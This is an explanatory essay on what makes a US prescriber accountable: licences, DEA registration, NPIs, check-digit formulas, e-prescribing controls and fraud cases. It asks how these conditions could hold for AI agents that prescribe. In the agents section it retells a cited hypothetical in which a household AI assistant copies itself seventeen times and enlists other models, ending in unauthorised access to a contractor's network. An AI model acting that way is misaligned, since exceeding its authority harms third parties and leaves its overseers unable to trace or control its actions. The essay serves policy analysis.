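# Credentials and Traceable Identity for AI Agents That Perform Regulated Acts

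## What makes a prescriber answerable for a prescription

In the United States, only certain people may prescribe drugs. States license doctors, dentists and some other professionals to practise, and for most of them the licence covers prescribing. Federal law restricts some drugs, such as opioids, stimulants and sedatives, because people misuse them or come to depend on them. To prescribe one of these controlled substances, a doctor also needs a registration from the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA), the federal agency that polices them. Prescribing drugs and signing off aircraft repairs are both regulated acts, which only an authorised person may lawfully perform.

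Prescribing is a good regulated act to study because it leaves a clear trail. An investigator can trace a bottle of tablets back to one person, who can lose the right to prescribe. AI systems have begun to act on people's behalf, and pilots in Utah have brought them into prescribing, so somebody has to decide whether tracing a prescription could still be useful when software made the choice.

### One prescription, from pen to regulator

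In an invented example, Dr Ruth Lindqvist, a family doctor, prescribes twenty tablets of oxycodone to Daniel Pruitt, who has a broken wrist. Oxycodone is an opioid painkiller in Schedule II, the most tightly restricted class of drugs that doctors may prescribe. Dr Lindqvist writes the prescription on paper, which is the simplest case.

Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Persons entitled to issue prescriptions*, only an individual practitioner may issue a prescription for a controlled substance. The practitioner must have authority to prescribe from the state that licenses her, and must either hold a DEA registration or fall under an exemption. Neither her clinic nor her receptionist can issue the prescription. The rule treats communicating a prescription separately from issuing it, and lets an employee or agent of the practitioner communicate it to a pharmacist, so the receptionist may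 carry the signed paper to the pharmacy.

Then there is the form itself. Training slides from the DEA list twelve items that a pharmacy must have before it can even consider filling such a prescription. Eight of them cover the date, the patient and the drug. The other four all concern the prescriber: her name, her registered address, her DEA registration number and her signature. A stamp will not do for the signature, presumably because anyone in the office can pick up a stamp. (The list is about to grow for some remote prescribing, under DEA's *Special Registrations for Telemedicine and Limited State Telemedicine Registrations* (2026).)

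Mr Pruitt hands the paper prescription to a pharmacist who has never met Dr Lindqvist. The pharmacist can check that the registration number belongs to a doctor of that name and that the registration covers Schedule II drugs, and she can ring the clinic if the dose looks odd. The prescriber has the main responsibility for proper prescribing, but under eCFR's *Purpose of issue of prescription* (2026) "a corresponding responsibility rests with the pharmacist who fills the prescription". An order written outside the usual course of treatment or legitimate research is not legally a prescription, and a pharmacist who knowingly fills such an order is open to penalties along with the doctor who wrote it. Because her livelihood is at risk, the pharmacist has a reason to make these checks, and she is well placed to catch a bad prescription.

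She fills this prescription, keeps the paper, and reports the sale to the state's prescription drug monitoring programme (PDMP), a database of dispensed controlled substances that records the patient, prescriber and pharmacy.

In September an investigator notices in that database that Dr Lindqvist's opioid prescriptions have tripled since the winter. He picks out thirty, including Mr Pruitt's, gets the originals from the pharmacies and asks her about each. She can hardly deny writing them. For Mr Pruitt she has a chart with an X-ray and a note of the examination. She explains that her prescriptions rose overall because she took on a retired colleague's patients, and the investigator takes the matter no further.

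If there had been no chart, the DEA could have sent her an order to show cause, which opens proceedings to deny, suspend or revoke a registration. If it saw imminent danger, it could have issued an immediate suspension order, which takes effect before any hearing. The state board could have taken action against her licence. In any of these cases she would have lost income and the respect of her colleagues, and she knew that in March.

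### Identity is one thing, authority another

Several things tied Dr Lindqvist to that piece of paper, and people often run them together.

An identifier is a number or name that singles out one actor and by itself grants no authority. The prescriber's identifiers include her National Provider Identifier (NPI), the permanent ten-digit number that identifies a US health care provider in claims and prescriptions. According to the *NPI Fact Sheet* from the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal health insurance agency, having an NPI does not ensure that a provider is licensed or credentialed.

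To prescribe oxycodone, she needs both a state licence to practise her profession and a DEA registration to handle controlled substances, which the agency issues under a unique number. Either the state or the DEA can withdraw the permission it gave without changing her name or her NPI.

A credential is a checkable statement by an issuer that a given actor holds a given authority. Making the statement checkable is the hard part. A framed certificate on a prescriber's clinic wall is a weak credential, because a pharmacist across town can't see it and it would still be there after the board struck her off. An entry in a register that the issuer keeps up to date is far better. A sanction is a loss that an authority can impose for misuse, from a reprimand to prison.

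A DEA number mixes identity with authority because it both identifies a registrant and indicates a permission. Detweiler explains in the trade magazine *Today's Veterinary Business* that the federal definition of "health care provider" excludes veterinarians, so they ended up using DEA numbers simply to identify themselves. Their professional association adopted a policy in 2011 discouraging this practice where no controlled drug was involved, and two years later a pharmacy standards body told pharmacies to accept a state licence number instead. Some pharmacies still ask for the DEA number, and every form that carries it unnecessarily gives forgers another place to copy it from.

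### Five conditions

Dr Lindqvist was answerable for the prescription because five things were true at once:

1. Others could identify the actor.
2. Someone relying on the act could check her authority to perform it.
3. A record of the act survived.
4. Somebody was in a position to notice misuse.
5. A sanction could reach someone who would mind it.

Such a list is easy to accept without examining it, so it helps to suppose that one condition at a time is not met, while the rest of the story stays the same.

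Suppose six doctors at a clinic shared one registration number and one stamp. An investigator could trace an oxycodone prescription to the clinic, but each doctor could say that one of the others had written it. If each doctor also wrote an individual code beside the shared number, the investigator could tell who had prescribed the drug. Sharing an authority does little harm as long as each person using it can be identified.

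Suppose a prescriber's registration had lapsed and the pharmacist had no way to find out. Everyone would know who wrote the prescription, but the pharmacist would still have dispensed the tablets, and could fairly argue that a false claim of authority looked the same as a true one.

If nobody had kept the paper prescription, the only evidence at September's interview would have been Dr Lindqvist's memory of ten tablets and the pharmacist's memory of ninety. If every pharmacy had kept its prescriptions but nobody had added them up, thirty unjustified prescriptions at thirty pharmacies would each have looked like ordinary treatment, and no one would have had a reason to investigate.

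A sanction would have no effect if the only party the DEA could punish were a shell company with no money. Even if an investigator proved the whole case, the owner could close the company and open another within days.

The list draws heavily on Mark Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), which defines accountability narrowly as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, an auditor or a parliament. The actor has to explain and justify their conduct, the forum can question them and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Scholars disagree about whether possible consequences are necessary, and some would settle for reporting and debate. Bovens thinks they are necessary because the possibility of sanctions distinguishes being held to account from merely providing information. By this definition, Dr Lindqvist was accountable in September even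 though she faced no consequences, because she could have faced them.

Bovens also distinguishes transparency from accountability, since making information open does not by itself mean that any particular forum will scrutinise it. Likewise, a complete computer log satisfies the condition about records but at best helps with the others, so it does not establish accountability by itself.

One element of his definition, the duty to explain, is not listed separately among the five conditions. For a doctor, it needs almost no separate provision once the other conditions hold, because the investigator can question her and she risks a great deal by lying. Software can also produce an explanation, but it has no career to lose if the explanation is false.

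### Where AI agents come in

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions through software tools with little step-by-step human direction, rather than only answering questions. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a report with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, identifies the ability to act directly on connected systems as the important difference between agents and earlier generative AI. Its companion report on agents calls for the ability to establish which agent did what, on whose behalf and with what authorisation, which are also questions that arise when investigating a prescription.

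An agent inside Dr Lindqvist's records system could read a patient's message asking for more tablets, review the chart, choose a drug and a dose, and send the order to the pharmacy. On a plain reading of the federal rule, if the drug is a controlled substance, the agent could do no more than the receptionist does, because only an individual practitioner may issue the prescription. But if lawmakers wanted to change that, or if a doctor were signing hundreds of the agent's choices a day without reading them, the five conditions would have to hold for the agent, which is quite unlike a doctor.

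The same agent configuration may run as thousands of simultaneous instances, according to *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026). The paper also reports that 45.6% of organisations run their agents on shared API keys (the passwords that programs use with one another), while only 21.9% treat agents as separate identities. Shared keys create the same problem as a shared stamp, but on a larger scale.

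*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) describes a hypothetical case in which a household's AI assistant makes seventeen copies of itself to speed up the internet connection, and the copies bring in other companies' models to help. Months later, the FBI arrives to investigate unauthorised access to a defence contractor's network. The logs contain an agent's precise name and build number, but nobody admits to running it, and the FBI cannot use the name to find out who did because no issuer stands behind it. The paper also argues that if regulators licensed the use of agents in medicine, patients and governments would need a way to trace each interaction to a compliant provider.

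An agent can also change overnight, whereas Dr Lindqvist on Wednesday is much the same doctor who passed her examinations. An agent's developer can swap the underlying model from one day to the next, but the agent's capabilities can also grow without any new code. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of an agent approved to read a calendar that later gains access to email, files or payments. A check of its authority on Monday may therefore be out of date by Tuesday. Even an unchanged agent is not fully predictable because, as Otsuka and colleagues note, the same model can give different outputs for the same input. They conclude that a credential verifying what an agent is cannot guarantee what it will do. The same is true of a doctor's credentials, but a doctor who is tempted to misbehave knows she could be investigated.

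*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) describes how sanctions work on an adult human: she feels them in liberty, money and standing, remembers them, and behaves differently next time. Under current arrangements, an AI agent cannot be jailed, has no property to take, and does not fear disgrace. Liability falls on a responsible person or company after the act, if one can be found. Air Canada failed to avoid liability by blaming its chatbot. A tribunal rejected its argument that the chatbot was in effect a separate legal entity, responsible for its own statements to a customer.

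Scholars disagree about whether punishing the humans is enough. Arbel and colleagues think it is not, because even a careful owner often cannot foresee or supervise what an agent decides. They want the law to be able to act on the agents themselves. Blycha and colleagues would link every agent to an identified legal person, and they regard personhood for AI as possible but problematic.

If a state wanted to let an AI agent prescribe as Dr Lindqvist did that Tuesday in March, with somebody as answerable for the prescription as she was, it would need to decide what the agent's credential attaches to, what binds each prescription to it, and how a regulator could withdraw the credential from every running copy of the agent. It would also need to decide who would have something to lose when an investigator arrived, as one did in September.

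## Issuing the authority and the numbers

Before Dr Lindqvist could prescribe oxycodone, she needed a state licence, an NPI and a DEA registration. Each comes from a different issuer, and the issuers check different things.

| | State licence | NPI | DEA registration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issuer | State licensing board | CMS | DEA |
| What the issuer checks | Training, examinations, professional record | Identifying details | State licence, disciplinary and criminal record, Social Security number, address |
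| How long it lasts | Until the state's renewal date, usually one to three years | Permanently | Three years |
| What it permits | Practising in that state, for most doctors including prescribing | Nothing | Handling controlled substances |

A doctor first needs a licence from a state medical board, which reviews her degree, examination results and supervised training, and asks about any trouble in other states. Neither CMS nor the DEA tests her medical knowledge. With the licence alone, she can prescribe antibiotics or blood-pressure tablets in her own state, because they are not controlled substances.

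According to the reference article *National Provider Identifier*, the digits of an NPI don't encode a provider's state or specialty, so a doctor can move from Ohio to Oregon and retrain as a psychiatrist and still keep the same number.

The U.S. Code requires anyone who dispenses controlled substances, which includes prescribing them, to register with the Attorney General, who delegates registration to the DEA. A practitioner's registration may last one to three years, and the DEA has set the term at three. The doctor may not transfer it without the government's written consent, and it ends automatically if she dies, stops practicing or surrenders it.

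Another section of the U.S. Code requires the DEA to register a practitioner whose state authorizes her to dispense controlled substances, but lets it refuse if registering her would be "inconsistent with the public interest". In effect, the state judges her competence and the DEA checks whether there is a reason to refuse. The agency must consider the state board's recommendation, her experience with controlled substances, any convictions for dealing or dispensing drugs, whether she has obeyed the drug laws, and any other conduct that may threaten public health and safety.

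DEA's *Practitioner's Manual* (2023) explains that a doctor needs a separate registration for each principal place of practice where she stores, administers or dispenses controlled drugs. If she only writes prescriptions at a second office in the same state, one registration covers both, but she needs another to work in a second state. A doctor can therefore have several DEA numbers but only one NPI. An investigator who counted her prescriptions under only one DEA number could miss those she wrote under the others.

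### What the check digits catch

Both numbers end in a check digit, which anyone can calculate from the digits before it. This lets a computer reject a mistyped number without looking anything up.

A DEA number has two characters followed by seven digits. Houck (2014), in *Practitioner DEA Registration Numbers*, explains that numbers for doctors, dentists, vets, hospitals and clinics start with A, B or F, and those for "mid-level" practitioners start with M. The second character is almost always the first letter of the registrant's name. So AB1234563 could belong to an invented Birchmere Hospital. The check goes like this:

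1. Add the first, third and fifth digits: 1 + 3 + 5 = 9.
2. Add the second, fourth and sixth digits and double the result: 2 + 4 + 6 = 12, which doubles to 24.
3. Add the two totals: 9 + 24 = 33.
4. Compare the last digit of that sum, 3, with the last digit of the DEA number, which is also 3.

If a clerk swaps two neighbouring digits and types AB1243563, the sum comes to 32. The last digit should then be 2, not 3, so the computer rejects the number. But the formula doesn't catch every error. If the clerk types a 7 for the 2, giving AB1734563, the sum is 43, and the computer accepts the wrong number because the sum still ends in 3. Doubling 7 gives 14 where doubling 2 gives 4, so the mistake adds 10 to the sum and leaves its final digit unchanged.

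The NPI uses the Luhn formula, the same one that credit cards use, which avoids this problem by adding up the two digits of any doubled number (14 becomes 1 + 4 = 5). Stedi's *National Provider Identifier (NPI)*, a software company's guide, works through 1234567893:

1. Take the first nine digits and double every other one, starting from the right. The digits 9, 7, 5, 3 and 1 become 18, 14, 10, 6 and 2.
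2. Add up the individual digits of those results: 1 + 8 + 1 + 4 + 1 + 0 + 6 + 2 = 23.
3. Add the digits that did not double: 8 + 6 + 4 + 2 = 20.
4. Add 24, for a total of 67.
5. Subtract from the next number ending in zero: 70 − 67 = 3, which is the tenth digit.

The 24 stands in for 80840, a prefix that would come before the NPI on a card, much as a bank card's opening digits show who issued it. Under the same procedure, those five digits always contribute 8 + 0 + 8 + 8 + 0 = 24, so programmers add the constant.

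The Luhn formula detects errors very well for a sum that a clerk could do by hand in 1954. According to Cook's *National Provider Identifier (NPI) and its checksum*, it catches every single-digit error and nearly all swaps of neighbouring digits. It misses 09 typed as 90.

These checks don't prevent fraud, because the formulas are public and anyone who follows the steps above can make up a number that passes. By Cook's count there are about 8.4 million NPIs, all starting with 1. The format allows 100 million such numbers with a correct check digit, so more than nine in ten of the numbers that would pass belong to nobody. A forger can also skip the arithmetic and copy a real number from an old prescription. HL7's *United States Drug Enforcement Agency (DEA) Number* (2024), an entry in a health-data standard, states that passing the check does not confirm that a DEA number is active or belongs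 to the person presenting it.

Format checks can also reject a legitimate prescriber. Houck found that the DEA had given a few individual practitioners numbers with a 9 as the second character, which the agency normally reserves for businesses whose names begin with a numeral. Those registrations were valid, but pharmacy software that checked for the usual pattern would have rejected them.

To learn more than that, a pharmacist has to consult the issuer's records. NPI Registry Lookup's *How to verify an NPI number* (2026) recommends checking the format, then checking in the CMS registry that the number is active, and then comparing the name and specialty with the provider's. For DEA numbers, the University of Wisconsin School of Pharmacy calls the arithmetic "the old method" in a handout and tells students to ask for a copy of the doctor's current registration certificate. Even a perfect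 match shows only that the number is Dr Lindqvist's, not that she is the one using it.

### How closely the DEA looks at applicants

If the number itself proves so little, a lot depends on how carefully the DEA decides who gets one. The agency had 81 registration specialists in July 2025, and a new application normally goes to one of them. The *Audit of the Drug Enforcement Administration's Registration Process for Medical Practitioners* (2026), by the Office of the Inspector General at the DEA's parent department, the DOJ, describes the specialist's checks. The specialist confirms that the applicant has given a proper address and answered the "liability questions" about past convictions and discipline. She then looks up the licence on the state board's website, runs background checks in one DEA database and two commercial ones, and checks the applicant's Social Security number against internal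 records of earlier investigations and surrendered registrations.

If the specialist finds something worrying, she must refer the applicant to a diversion investigator, who works to keep legal drugs out of the illegal market. Otherwise she records that she has done the checks, and the system produces a DEA number. Supervisors generally do not look at the file again, and the DEA has no standard programme for testing whether its specialists get things right.

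This at least looks like more than the agency used to do. In the DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *Review of the Drug Enforcement Administration's Regulatory and Enforcement Efforts* (2019), several investigators described approving anyone who had a valid state licence and answered "no" to every liability question, without checking further with the state board. A DEA manager said that with 1.7 million registrants, the agency couldn't tell who was lying unless it already had the damaging information. One investigator said some of her colleagues did not follow up even when an applicant answered "yes".

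The same review found that even when nobody lies, the DEA may not learn that a pharmacy has a new owner. If one corporation buys another that owns a pharmacy, the pharmacy's registration can continue because the legal entity that holds it still exists. This problem doesn't arise for individual doctors, but it matters for any plan to register companies.

False answers do sometimes lead to refusal. In a default decision published in October 2025, the DEA turned down a physician assistant in Minnesota after alleging that he had materially falsified several applications (DEA, 2025).

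Renewals get much less attention. The DEA received over 2.1 million new and renewal applications in fiscal years 2022 to 2024, and its computer system approved about 1.5 million renewals without a second review by a specialist or investigator. The public version of the 2026 audit blacks out details of what the software checks, but the auditors concluded that the DEA was relying on the "good faith and veracity" of people renewing. When the auditors asked whether anyone had assessed the risks before switching the system on, officials could not find a record of it.

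The DEA agreed to all five of the audit's recommendations but objected to the phrase "auto-approved", because a practitioner has to log in with details from her current certificate, complete six sections of an online form and accept a warning about her legal responsibility for what she has submitted. The auditors replied that they had taken the phrase from the DEA's own documents. The objection is also weak because nearly all of these steps are work for the applicant, and a doctor whose state board put her on probation last year could complete the form as easily as anyone else.

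The specialists would struggle to take over the renewals. They handled 672,363 applications in three years, or roughly eleven per specialist per working day. They also give presentations and answer questions from the public. Nineteen of their 100 posts were vacant during a federal hiring freeze.

The auditors checked 300 active DEA registrants against state records and found that 297 had current licences and three had expired ones. Eight of the 300 had arrests and periods of probation on their state records. The DEA had referred only two of them for further review, though its rules required it to refer all eight. When it went back to the other six in February 2026, it found no misconduct involving controlled substances. The auditors chose the sample by judgement, so its percentages can't be generalised to the whole register. They also cite a larger check in 2016 by the Government Accountability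 Office, Congress's auditor, which looked at 1.4 million registrants and flagged 864 as possibly ineligible or risky, including some who were in prison or dead.

By these figures, nearly all registrations are sound, but the DEA has no routine way of finding the ones that aren't. The three expired licences illustrate this. A DEA registration depends on a state licence, but the two expire on different dates. If nobody compares them again after the first approval, a doctor can keep the federal registration when the state licence is no longer valid.

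Inspections could make up for some of this, but doctors have mostly escaped those too. *Administrative Actions* (Hamilton, 2023), a set of slides by a DEA section chief, lists the registrants due for a scheduled investigation every one to five years: manufacturers, distributors, importers, exporters and narcotic treatment programmes. The list does not include ordinary prescribers. As of April 2025 the DEA had fewer than 700 investigators for over 1.9 million medical practitioners, and it generally investigated one only after a complaint or a tip. Practitioners pay $888 for a three-year registration, and their fees make up more than 94% of the income of the programme responsible for policing them. The agency added some practitioners to its 2026 inspection plan, but did not explain to the auditors how it had chosen the number.

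The DEA also takes applicants' word that they have completed required training. Since June 2023, practitioners other than veterinarians have had to complete a one-time, eight-hour training on treating addiction. Applicants confirm that they have done so by ticking a box. All 14 specialists the auditors interviewed confirmed that nobody asks for a certificate unless an investigator later wants one.

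Until the end of 2022, some of this information appeared on the prescription itself. Doctors who took special training to prescribe certain addiction medicines received a second identifier, the X-number, and had to write it on those prescriptions, so pharmacists could see that they had the extra permission. Congress abolished the system so that more doctors could treat addiction. That may well have been worth it, but pharmacists can no longer tell from the prescription whether the doctor did the training.

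### Prescribing under a hospital's number

Some doctors prescribe controlled drugs without having a DEA registration at all. Young doctors in training are the usual case. A hospital can hold a registration, and eCFR's *Exemption of agents and employees; affiliated practitioners* lets its staff prescribe under it if six conditions hold:

- The doctor is acting in the usual course of professional practice.
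- State law allows her to prescribe.
- The hospital has verified this.
- She stays within the scope of her job there.
- The hospital authorises her and gives her an individual code, which follows its DEA number after a hyphen.
- The hospital keeps a current list of codes and names, and shows it on request to law enforcement and to other registrants, such as pharmacies.

If Dr Osei trains at Birchmere Hospital, her prescriptions might carry the number AB1234563-A12. An investigator can use the number to identify the hospital, which can then find Dr Osei on its list. If the list is correct, this takes only one more phone call than finding Dr Lindqvist did.

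An investigator needs that list to trace the code to Dr Osei, because the DEA never issued her a number and has no registration in her name. The check digit covers only the seven digits of the hospital's number, so a suffix mistyped as A21 instead of A12 will pass and may point to a colleague. The rule also requires only a *current* list. Suppose Dr Osei leaves in June and the hospital gives A12 to her replacement in July. An investigator who arrives in September with a prescription from March will get the wrong doctor's name unless someone kept the old list. A sensible hospital would avoid this error by never reusing a code.

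The arrangement also moves the vetting to the hospital. The rule makes the hospital confirm that Dr Osei may prescribe, so nobody at the DEA has looked into her record. This may not make the vetting much worse, since a hospital sees its doctors every day and the DEA knows most registrants only from a web form. The hospital can also cancel her code without waiting for the DEA, and it has a strong reason to do so if she misbehaves, because its own registration is at risk.

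Dr Lindqvist could not do the same for a junior doctor at her family practice. Under the same rule, a doctor employed by another doctor may administer or hand out controlled drugs on the employer's registration, but needs her own registration to prescribe them.

### What an assistant may do

Dr Lindqvist's receptionist carries the doctor's prescriptions to the pharmacy. She has no code or registration and doesn't need them. In law she is the doctor's agent, in the older sense of a person who acts for someone else with that person's consent and under their control. *Role of Authorized Agents in Communicating Controlled Substance Prescriptions to Pharmacies* (2010) is DEA's fullest account of the limits of her role.

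The receptionist may not decide that a patient needs the drug, because the practitioner cannot delegate that judgement. Once Dr Lindqvist has decided, and has specified the drug, strength, quantity and directions, the receptionist may write up the prescription and bring it to her. Dr Lindqvist must then review and personally sign it, either on paper as she would sign a cheque, or electronically under separate rules.

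What the receptionist may do to deliver a prescription depends on the drug. For Schedules III to V, which are less tightly restricted than oxycodone, she may phone the pharmacy and read out a prescription the doctor dictated to her, or fax one the doctor signed. For Schedule II drugs, the pharmacist usually needs the signed original or an electronic prescription, although the receptionist may fax a signed one for a patient in a hospice or a long-term care home. In an emergency, a doctor can order a Schedule II drug by phone, but the doctor must make the call personally. A pharmacist who doesn't know the doctor must make a reasonable effort to confirm the doctor's identity, for example by calling back.

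For traceability, this is nearly the reverse of the hospital arrangement. The prescription carries Dr Lindqvist's name and number whoever typed it, and she is responsible if it breaks the rules. An investigator can go straight to her but may never learn that the receptionist exists, because a prescription doesn't have to include the receptionist's name.

This works well unless the doctor and the assistant disagree about what happened. A phoned prescription has no signature to settle the matter, only the pharmacist's note of the call. DEA guidance addresses this partly through the pharmacist, who may have a duty to ask questions if there is reason to think an agent is calling. The agency also wants agents to be easy to identify, and it leaves the choice of agent to the practitioner, who is responsible for the result. A nursing-home nurse does not become a doctor's agent just by working with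 the doctor's patients. Unless the doctor employs the nurse, both generally have to take deliberate steps to set up the relationship.

Software fits these rules poorly. The statute defines an agent as an "authorized person", and the common-law definition that the DEA borrows requires the agent to consent to the role. Even if a court overlooked both points, the doctor must specify the prescription before the agent writes it up. A receptionist who chose the dose herself and brought it in for signature would have exceeded her role, even if the doctor would have chosen the same dose. On a literal reading, so would a program that did the same.

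## Proving who signs, and how identities are stolen

Dr Lindqvist signed Mr Pruitt's prescription with a pen. If she had sent it electronically, the pharmacist would have had no handwriting to check. The DEA did not allow electronic prescriptions for controlled substances until 2010. *Electronic Prescriptions for Controlled Substances* (2010), which sets out the DEA's new rule and the reasons for it, describes how doctors were already sending prescriptions for other drugs. Some software companies let people enrol online as doctors without checking who they were. Most programs relied on passwords, which a colleague in a busy clinic could easily watch a doctor type. Outside closed hospital systems, three to five companies handled each prescription on its way to the pharmacy. A misspelled drug name sometimes exposed a forged paper prescription, but software with drop-down menus prevents such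 mistakes.

A doctor who had been selling prescriptions could therefore blame an impostor, a colleague who knew her password, or someone who handled the prescription in transit, and the DEA would have struggled to disprove it. An innocent doctor would have had just as much trouble proving her innocence.

The DEA responded with a series of controls, and eCFR's *Electronic Prescriptions* gives them as they stood in August 2026. (The telemedicine rule that DEA published in December amends other parts of the regulations, not this one.)

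### Signing on a screen

The first step is identity proofing, which means establishing that the person asking to sign as Dr Lindqvist is Dr Lindqvist. For a doctor in private practice, the rule assigns this to a federally approved company that has no other part in her prescribing. The company must meet Level 3 on a scale from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes federal technical standards. The scale runs from Level 1, which requires no proof of identity, to Level 4, which requires the applicant to appear in person.

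At Level 3 she can apply in person or remotely. If she applies in person, the company compares her face with a government photo ID and checks her name, address and date of birth against official or credit records. If she applies remotely, it checks a government ID number and a financial account number against similar records, then confirms that she receives messages at the address or phone number she gave. NIST has since retired this scale, but the DEA's rule still cites it.

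Hospitals may do the identity proofing for their own doctors. They don't have to meet Level 3, because they have already vetted the doctors, but someone in the credentialing office must compare each doctor with their photo ID in person.

Dr Lindqvist then receives what the DEA calls an authentication credential, for example a password and a small device that generates codes. The company has to issue it through two channels, such as email and post, so that a thief reading her email can't get the whole credential. The credential proves who she is but doesn't authorize her to prescribe. The DEA expected some clinics to get one for every member of staff, including the receptionist.

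Two people inside the clinic must grant Dr Lindqvist permission to sign. One of them must check that her DEA registration and state licence are current. One enters her name in the software, and the other, who must be a DEA registrant, approves the entry. An impostor who had fooled the proofing company would still need a real registrant's approval, and a dishonest office manager could not grant permission alone.

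The DEA first proposed that software companies check every doctor's registration weekly. Several companies objected, and the agency dropped the idea, reasoning that a doctor's colleagues would usually know if she was in trouble. The agency admitted that relying on colleagues would not stop a doctor who works alone from signing after her registration lapsed, but pointed out that she would be creating evidence against herself.

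With all that in place, a prescription goes like this:

1. The receptionist may type it in. The software shows Dr Lindqvist the date, the patient, the drug, the strength, the quantity and the directions, along with her own name, address and DEA number.
2. She marks it as ready to sign. If anyone changes it after that, she has to review it again.
3. While the details are still on the screen, a notice warns her that the next step is her legal signature and that nobody else may complete it.
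4. She supplies two of three things: something she knows, such as a password; something she has, such as the code device; or a physical feature, such as a fingerprint.
5. The software records the time, seals the prescription with a digital signature and sends it.

She may sign several prescriptions at once for the same patient, but not for a whole day's patients together. The rule slows down signing without reading but doesn't prevent it.

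The DEA required two factors because a thief can learn a password without its owner noticing, but a doctor is likely to notice if her code device is missing. One practitioners' organisation recommended dropping the second factor for doctors who use a fingerprint or other physical feature. The agency refused because fingerprint readers make mistakes. Under the rule, a reader may wrongly accept up to one impostor in a thousand.

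The digital signature shows whether anyone has altered the prescription since it was signed. The software computes a short string of characters from the prescription, called a hash, which changes if even one digit of the prescription changes. It then uses a secret key to turn the hash into a signature, which anyone with the matching public key can check against the prescription. If somebody changes twenty tablets to ninety, the check fails.

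Dr Lindqvist may have her own secret key, but she doesn't need one. If she has none, the software signs with its own key, and the pharmacy receives only a data field stating that she signed. The signature then shows that nobody has changed the prescription since the software accepted her two factors, but not that she supplied them.

When the prescription arrives, the pharmacy's software or the last company on the route seals a second copy. An investigator can compare the two copies to tell whether somebody altered the prescription on the way. Neither doctors nor pharmacies choose the companies that carry prescriptions between them, so the DEA decided not to regulate those companies and accepted that it would detect tampering only after it happened.

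The software also keeps a log of who created, changed and signed each prescription. At least once a day it must search the log for trouble, such as attempted break-ins or changes to the list of people who may sign. If the people who manage access find a security incident that could have affected the prescription records, they must report it to the DEA and the software company within one business day.

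Three technology firms suggested a detailed log in place of the second authentication factor. The DEA replied that a log can't establish who issued a prescription, because if a thief signs with a doctor's factors, the doctor's name will appear in the log.

### Accounts the doctors never opened

A group led by Benjamin Washington impersonated doctors when enrolling for e-prescribing accounts. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Maryland Man Sentenced to More Than 5 Years in Federal Prison*, the group collected the personal details of dozens of doctors between September 2020 and May 2023, including their NPIs and DEA numbers. They obtained fake driving licences in the doctors' names and bribed phone company employees to hand over the doctors' phone numbers. They used these to open the accounts, then sent at least 5,600 prescriptions for drugs such as oxycodone and codeine syrup. Accomplices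 collected the drugs from pharmacies around the country.

Identity proofing failed here because the impostors had the photo ID, matching personal details and working phone that it relies on. Prosecutors didn't explain how the accounts got past the two-person approval, but that check depends on an honest registrant at an existing clinic and offers little protection when the same gang sets up the whole account.

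Over the whole period, the group averaged about 170 prescriptions a month, spread across dozens of names. In 2010 the DEA had warned that thieves might steal many identities and use each one sparingly so that no pharmacy or state monitoring programme would notice anything odd.

The FBI and the DEA investigated, but prosecutors did not say in their announcement what first alerted them. A judge in Los Angeles sentenced Washington to 65 months in prison in January 2026. One accomplice, Micah Lee, had pleaded guilty the month before.

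### Accounts taken from the doctors

Devin Magarian of Florida took over accounts that real doctors were already using, so he didn't need to enrol under anyone's name. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Florida Man Charged with Conspiracy to Distribute Oxycodone*, between December 2022 and March 2024 many of the doctors received floods of text messages for days, then lost control of their phones and, with them, their prescribing accounts. The rule requires two separate proofs so that a thief has to steal two things, but in these cases control of one phone was enough to get into the account.

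Bots then generated fake patients, with names, addresses and dates of birth, and within hours sent thousands of prescriptions to pharmacies where accomplices were waiting. DEA's *FL Man Who Allegedly Commandeered E-Prescribing Privileges of Doctors Charged* (2024) adds that Magarian allegedly told customers on the messaging app Telegram when the next batch was coming, so they could order in advance. He made between $75,000 and $250,000 a month, mostly in cryptocurrency.

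Insurance Journal (2024) reported that the local district attorney, Anne Donnelly, compared the scheme to stealing a doctor's prescription pad. The scheme was much worse, because a pad runs out and someone has to fill in each sheet. At half a minute each, a real doctor would need more than eight hours to sign a thousand prescriptions. The DEA's rule doesn't limit how fast an account may sign, and a sudden burst of prescriptions isn't on the minimum list of events that the daily search must look for. Even if it were, a daily search could easily come too late. Rules for AI agents should address signing speed, because all such agents can sign far faster than a doctor.

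Investigators connected the cases partly because dozens of doctors reported the same strange trouble with their phones. Police arrested Magarian in New York in January 2024. Mullarkey (2026) reported in *Florida man pleads guilty in prescription oxycodone scheme that victimized Nassau doctors* that Magarian pleaded guilty on 23 November 2026 and faces more than 40 years in prison. The number of prescriptions is uncertain. Donnelly spoke of tens of thousands, while the federal charges refer to thousands.

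### Billing Medicare under another name

A provider's identity is also worth money even when no drugs are involved. Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older and disabled people, pays claims that identify the provider by name and NPI, so a provider barred from Medicare can keep earning by billing as someone else.

Kenneth Mitchell, a Michigan podiatrist, treated residents of adult foster homes. In 2015, Medicare revoked his right to participate. According to Becker's ASC's *Physician sentenced for billing Medicare $1.8M under false identity*, he then persuaded his partner to enrol in Medicare and open a new clinic, and kept billing under the partner's name. He billed Medicare $1.8 million through the scheme, and a court sentenced him to seven years in prison. After his indictment, he forged at least one signature on a letter to the federal health department.

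Mitchell did not need fake documents, because his partner was a real physician who did enrol. A better identity check would have made no difference. The sanction applied only to Mitchell, who carried on behind a different name and a new clinic.

Proof of identity also can't show whether a doctor did the work he describes. Timothy Sutton, an Ohio doctor, lied about having examined patients as part of a scheme to bill Medicare for more than $14.5 million. He pleaded guilty to aggravated identity theft, conspiracy and false statements, and the U.S. Attorney's Office in Cleveland announced his 64-month sentence in January 2026. Checking Sutton's identity would not have exposed his lies about the examinations. The DEA wrote in 2010 that identity proofing would not prevent a registrant from issuing invalid prescriptions or letting her staff use her name.

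### Clearing an honest doctor's name

Suppose a pharmacist in another state calls Dr Lindqvist about a patient she has never heard of, and she learns that someone has issued 400 prescriptions in her name. She now has one business day to tell the DEA and the people who manage access at her clinic.

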